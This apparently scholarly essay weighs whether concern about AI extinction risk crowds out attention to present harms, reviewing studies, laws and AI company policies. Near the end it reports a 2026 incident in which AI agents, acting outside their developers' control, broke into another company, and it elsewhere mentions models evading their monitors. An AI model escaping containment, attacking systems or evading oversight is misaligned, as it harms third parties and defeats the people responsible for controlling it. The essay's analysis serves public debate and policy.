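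Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that present harms were getting less attention and found few. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it still received funding. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect on funding for AI ethics, which could have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. One author also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A better test would follow the same donors over time and check whether they cut other AI grants when they began funding work on extinction risk.

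The legislative record doesn't show a simple shift of attention from present harms to extinction. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic harm, so legislators respond to warnings about it, but that alone doesn't show that they dropped other bills to pass these.

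President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered both present and future harms. It addressed bias, fraud and job losses, and set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for identifying potentially dangerous models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and issued another about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. This removed protections against both kinds of harm because the new government wanted fewer restrictions on AI. That policy may hinder people concerned about either kind of harm more than competing with each other for attention does.

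The best evidence that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms may be OpenAI's 2025 decision to take persuasion off its list of dangerous capabilities, using a standard designed for catastrophes. OpenAI could still address manipulation under its other policies, so the change doesn't prove that it did less about the problem overall.

The evidence on media coverage is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to support their claim that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. But a newspaper could print more stories about extinction because it was printing more about AI overall. To find out whether stories about extinction displaced stories about present harms, researchers would have to count both over several years.

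### Who disappears from the story?

Even if budgets and laws stay the same, warnings about AI can leave out the people who create the danger. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined academic papers for assumptions of this kind.

On 27 September 2024, three researchers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 that did not fit their criteria after reading the papers in full. That left 81 peer-reviewed papers in English whose main subject was existential risk and the role of AI in it. At least two of the researchers read each one.

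Many of the papers define AI by how it competes with humans, and treat its success at games such as chess and Go as a sign of general ability. Bareis and colleagues object that a machine can win at Go and be useless at nearly everything else. A "considerable proportion" of the papers link the loss of human control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. They often assume that machines will eventually become conscious, although philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about whether more computation could ever produce consciousness.

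The papers also make very different forecasts. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that a particular kind of AI could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Others expect no warning, because AI might pass from below human ability to far above it almost at once. Bareis and colleagues think exact figures make guesses look objective and turn their authors into "experts". They add that claiming a measure would reduce the risk by a given percentage already implies that somebody should adopt it.

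The most important finding for this dispute is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and political support that advanced AI would need, or who owns them. Most describe AI becoming more capable without mentioning that someone has to pay for it. Thorstad is an exception, because he asks whether engineers can keep making transistors smaller. Leggett compares an AI beyond human control to the corporate economy, which he thinks already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

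This omission matters because every item on the list gives somebody a way to intervene. A government can refuse permission for a data centre or restrict the sale of chips, but it can't intervene in "AI" in general. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the related complaint that grand promises about AI present private companies as the rightful stewards of humanity's future.

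Ordinary grammar can have a similar effect. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the role of a speaker. They prefer to call an AI that pursues goals an "agentic tool", because people still set its goals and limits. If a welfare office uses software to assess claims, saying "the AI refused her benefits" leaves out the officials who bought the software and decided not to check its results.

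Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their review missed work outside the two databases it searched, and that critics of the field seem to publish elsewhere. The search also excluded the books by Bostrom and Ord that made the subject famous, and the safety frameworks that AI companies follow, which set out in much more detail who must do what. The search ended almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Phrases such as "a considerable proportion" make it hard to tell whether 20 or 50 of the 81 papers share an assumption.

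Some of their conclusions also go further than their evidence. They dismiss AI takeover as a "wishful worry" that policymakers need not prioritise, partly because papers about it rely on doubtful claims about consciousness. But Carlsmith's argument requires an AI that can plan and act, not a conscious one. They also list Marc Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he rejects warnings about it.

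### Three stories about AI

People who focus on present harms can tell a one-sided story too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts that express very different fears and hopes: Andreessen's manifesto; one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that technology does to marginalised people.

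| Text | What will happen without the right action | Who should act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Governments, together | A global "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Regulation and fear cause stagnation | Entrepreneurs | Free markets and fewer rules |
| DAIR, 2022 | Technology entrenches existing inequality | The communities it affects | Research they help to lead, and refusal to build harmful systems |

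Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts are deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That seems unfair, since a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Their criticism is stronger when applied to the texts' narrow choice of remedies. Someone who accepts only a global off switch may overlook a useful liability law, and someone who thinks every AI system serves the powerful may not bother to improve one that helps people.

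The comparison relies on a single text for each position, and other people in each camp hold milder views. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they don't know how these stories reach policymakers. Their study can therefore help readers notice who a story gives power to, but it can't show that any of the stories changed a law.

### Can the same rules serve both?

In reply to the distraction claim, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention to one risk doesn't always reduce attention to another, and that worries about the future can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, studies the loss of human control over AI as well as misuse and bias. A single law could also serve both concerns. If it gave independent auditors access to a company's models, they could test whether a model discriminates against applicants with foreign names and whether it tries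 to evade its monitors.

How much a rule helps with both present harms and extinction risk depends on how legislators write it. Software that wrongly rejected thousands of tenants, for example, would probably not meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. Some methods also address only one of the two problems. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased or abusive text from training data might reduce today's harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

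Loi and colleagues see a deeper conflict. They argue that once expected value calculations include all future people, extinction outweighs any violation of a living person's rights, so genuine dialogue is impossible while this method dominates. Their objection is strong against someone who holds the total view and decides every question by expected value. It has much less force against Shulman and Thornley, who justify spending on catastrophic risks by how many people alive today it would save.

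Present harms can also increase existential risk. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with the next great threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could worsen dangers researchers have already identified. This gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about discrimination and surveillance, but it isn't the main reason. A man wrongly arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match deserves a remedy even if his arrest has no effect on humanity's survival.

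Present and future harms are also hard to separate because preventing a harm requires thinking about it early. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that algorithmic discrimination has done less damage than people might have feared because researchers exposed the danger early and proposed ways to reduce it. This is plausible, although the essay doesn't measure how much harm the researchers' work prevented. It recommends focusing on plausible extensions of existing AI and on specific features that make good or bad outcomes more likely. This would include agents that can use a computer as well as a person can, but not a purely hypothetical superintelligence, which nobody can yet examine or redesign.

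Oldenburg and Papyshev would rely even more on experience. They want governments to record the harms AI causes, give victims a way to complain and obtain redress, test rules on a small scale and revise them. They say few people harmed by AI now receive compensation. These measures would help people whom existing systems treat badly, but a government can't learn from an extinction. They answer that safety rules for nuclear power improved after accidents and near misses, and that most AI failures are also visible and small. They leave open whether this comparison holds for a superintelligent system.

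### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave both sides an example to cite. It did real harm to an identifiable victim, and it also involved something that researchers on existential risk had long warned about, an AI acting outside its developers' control in pursuit of a goal they had given it. After the attack, critics could no longer treat every loss of control as speculation about the distant future.

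People can still describe the attack in ways that assign responsibility very differently. If a news report describes rogue agents attacking a company, readers may think mainly about the agents' goals. If it describes OpenAI running powerful agents in an environment that failed to contain them, readers are more likely to ask who approved the test. California's attorney general took the second approach when he sued OpenAI over the attack. He didn't need an estimate of the chance of extinction or a special law on superintelligence to bring the case.

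Outside these incidents, present and future harms are much easier to tell apart. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not help an artist whose work a company used without permission or a tenant whom a landlord's software wrongly rejected. They still have to compete with a more dramatic danger for the time of lawyers, journalists and regulators. If a state has five investigators who understand AI and sends all of them to OpenAI, nobody is left to look into the tenant's complaint, whether the attack was a warning of extinction or an ordinary security failure.
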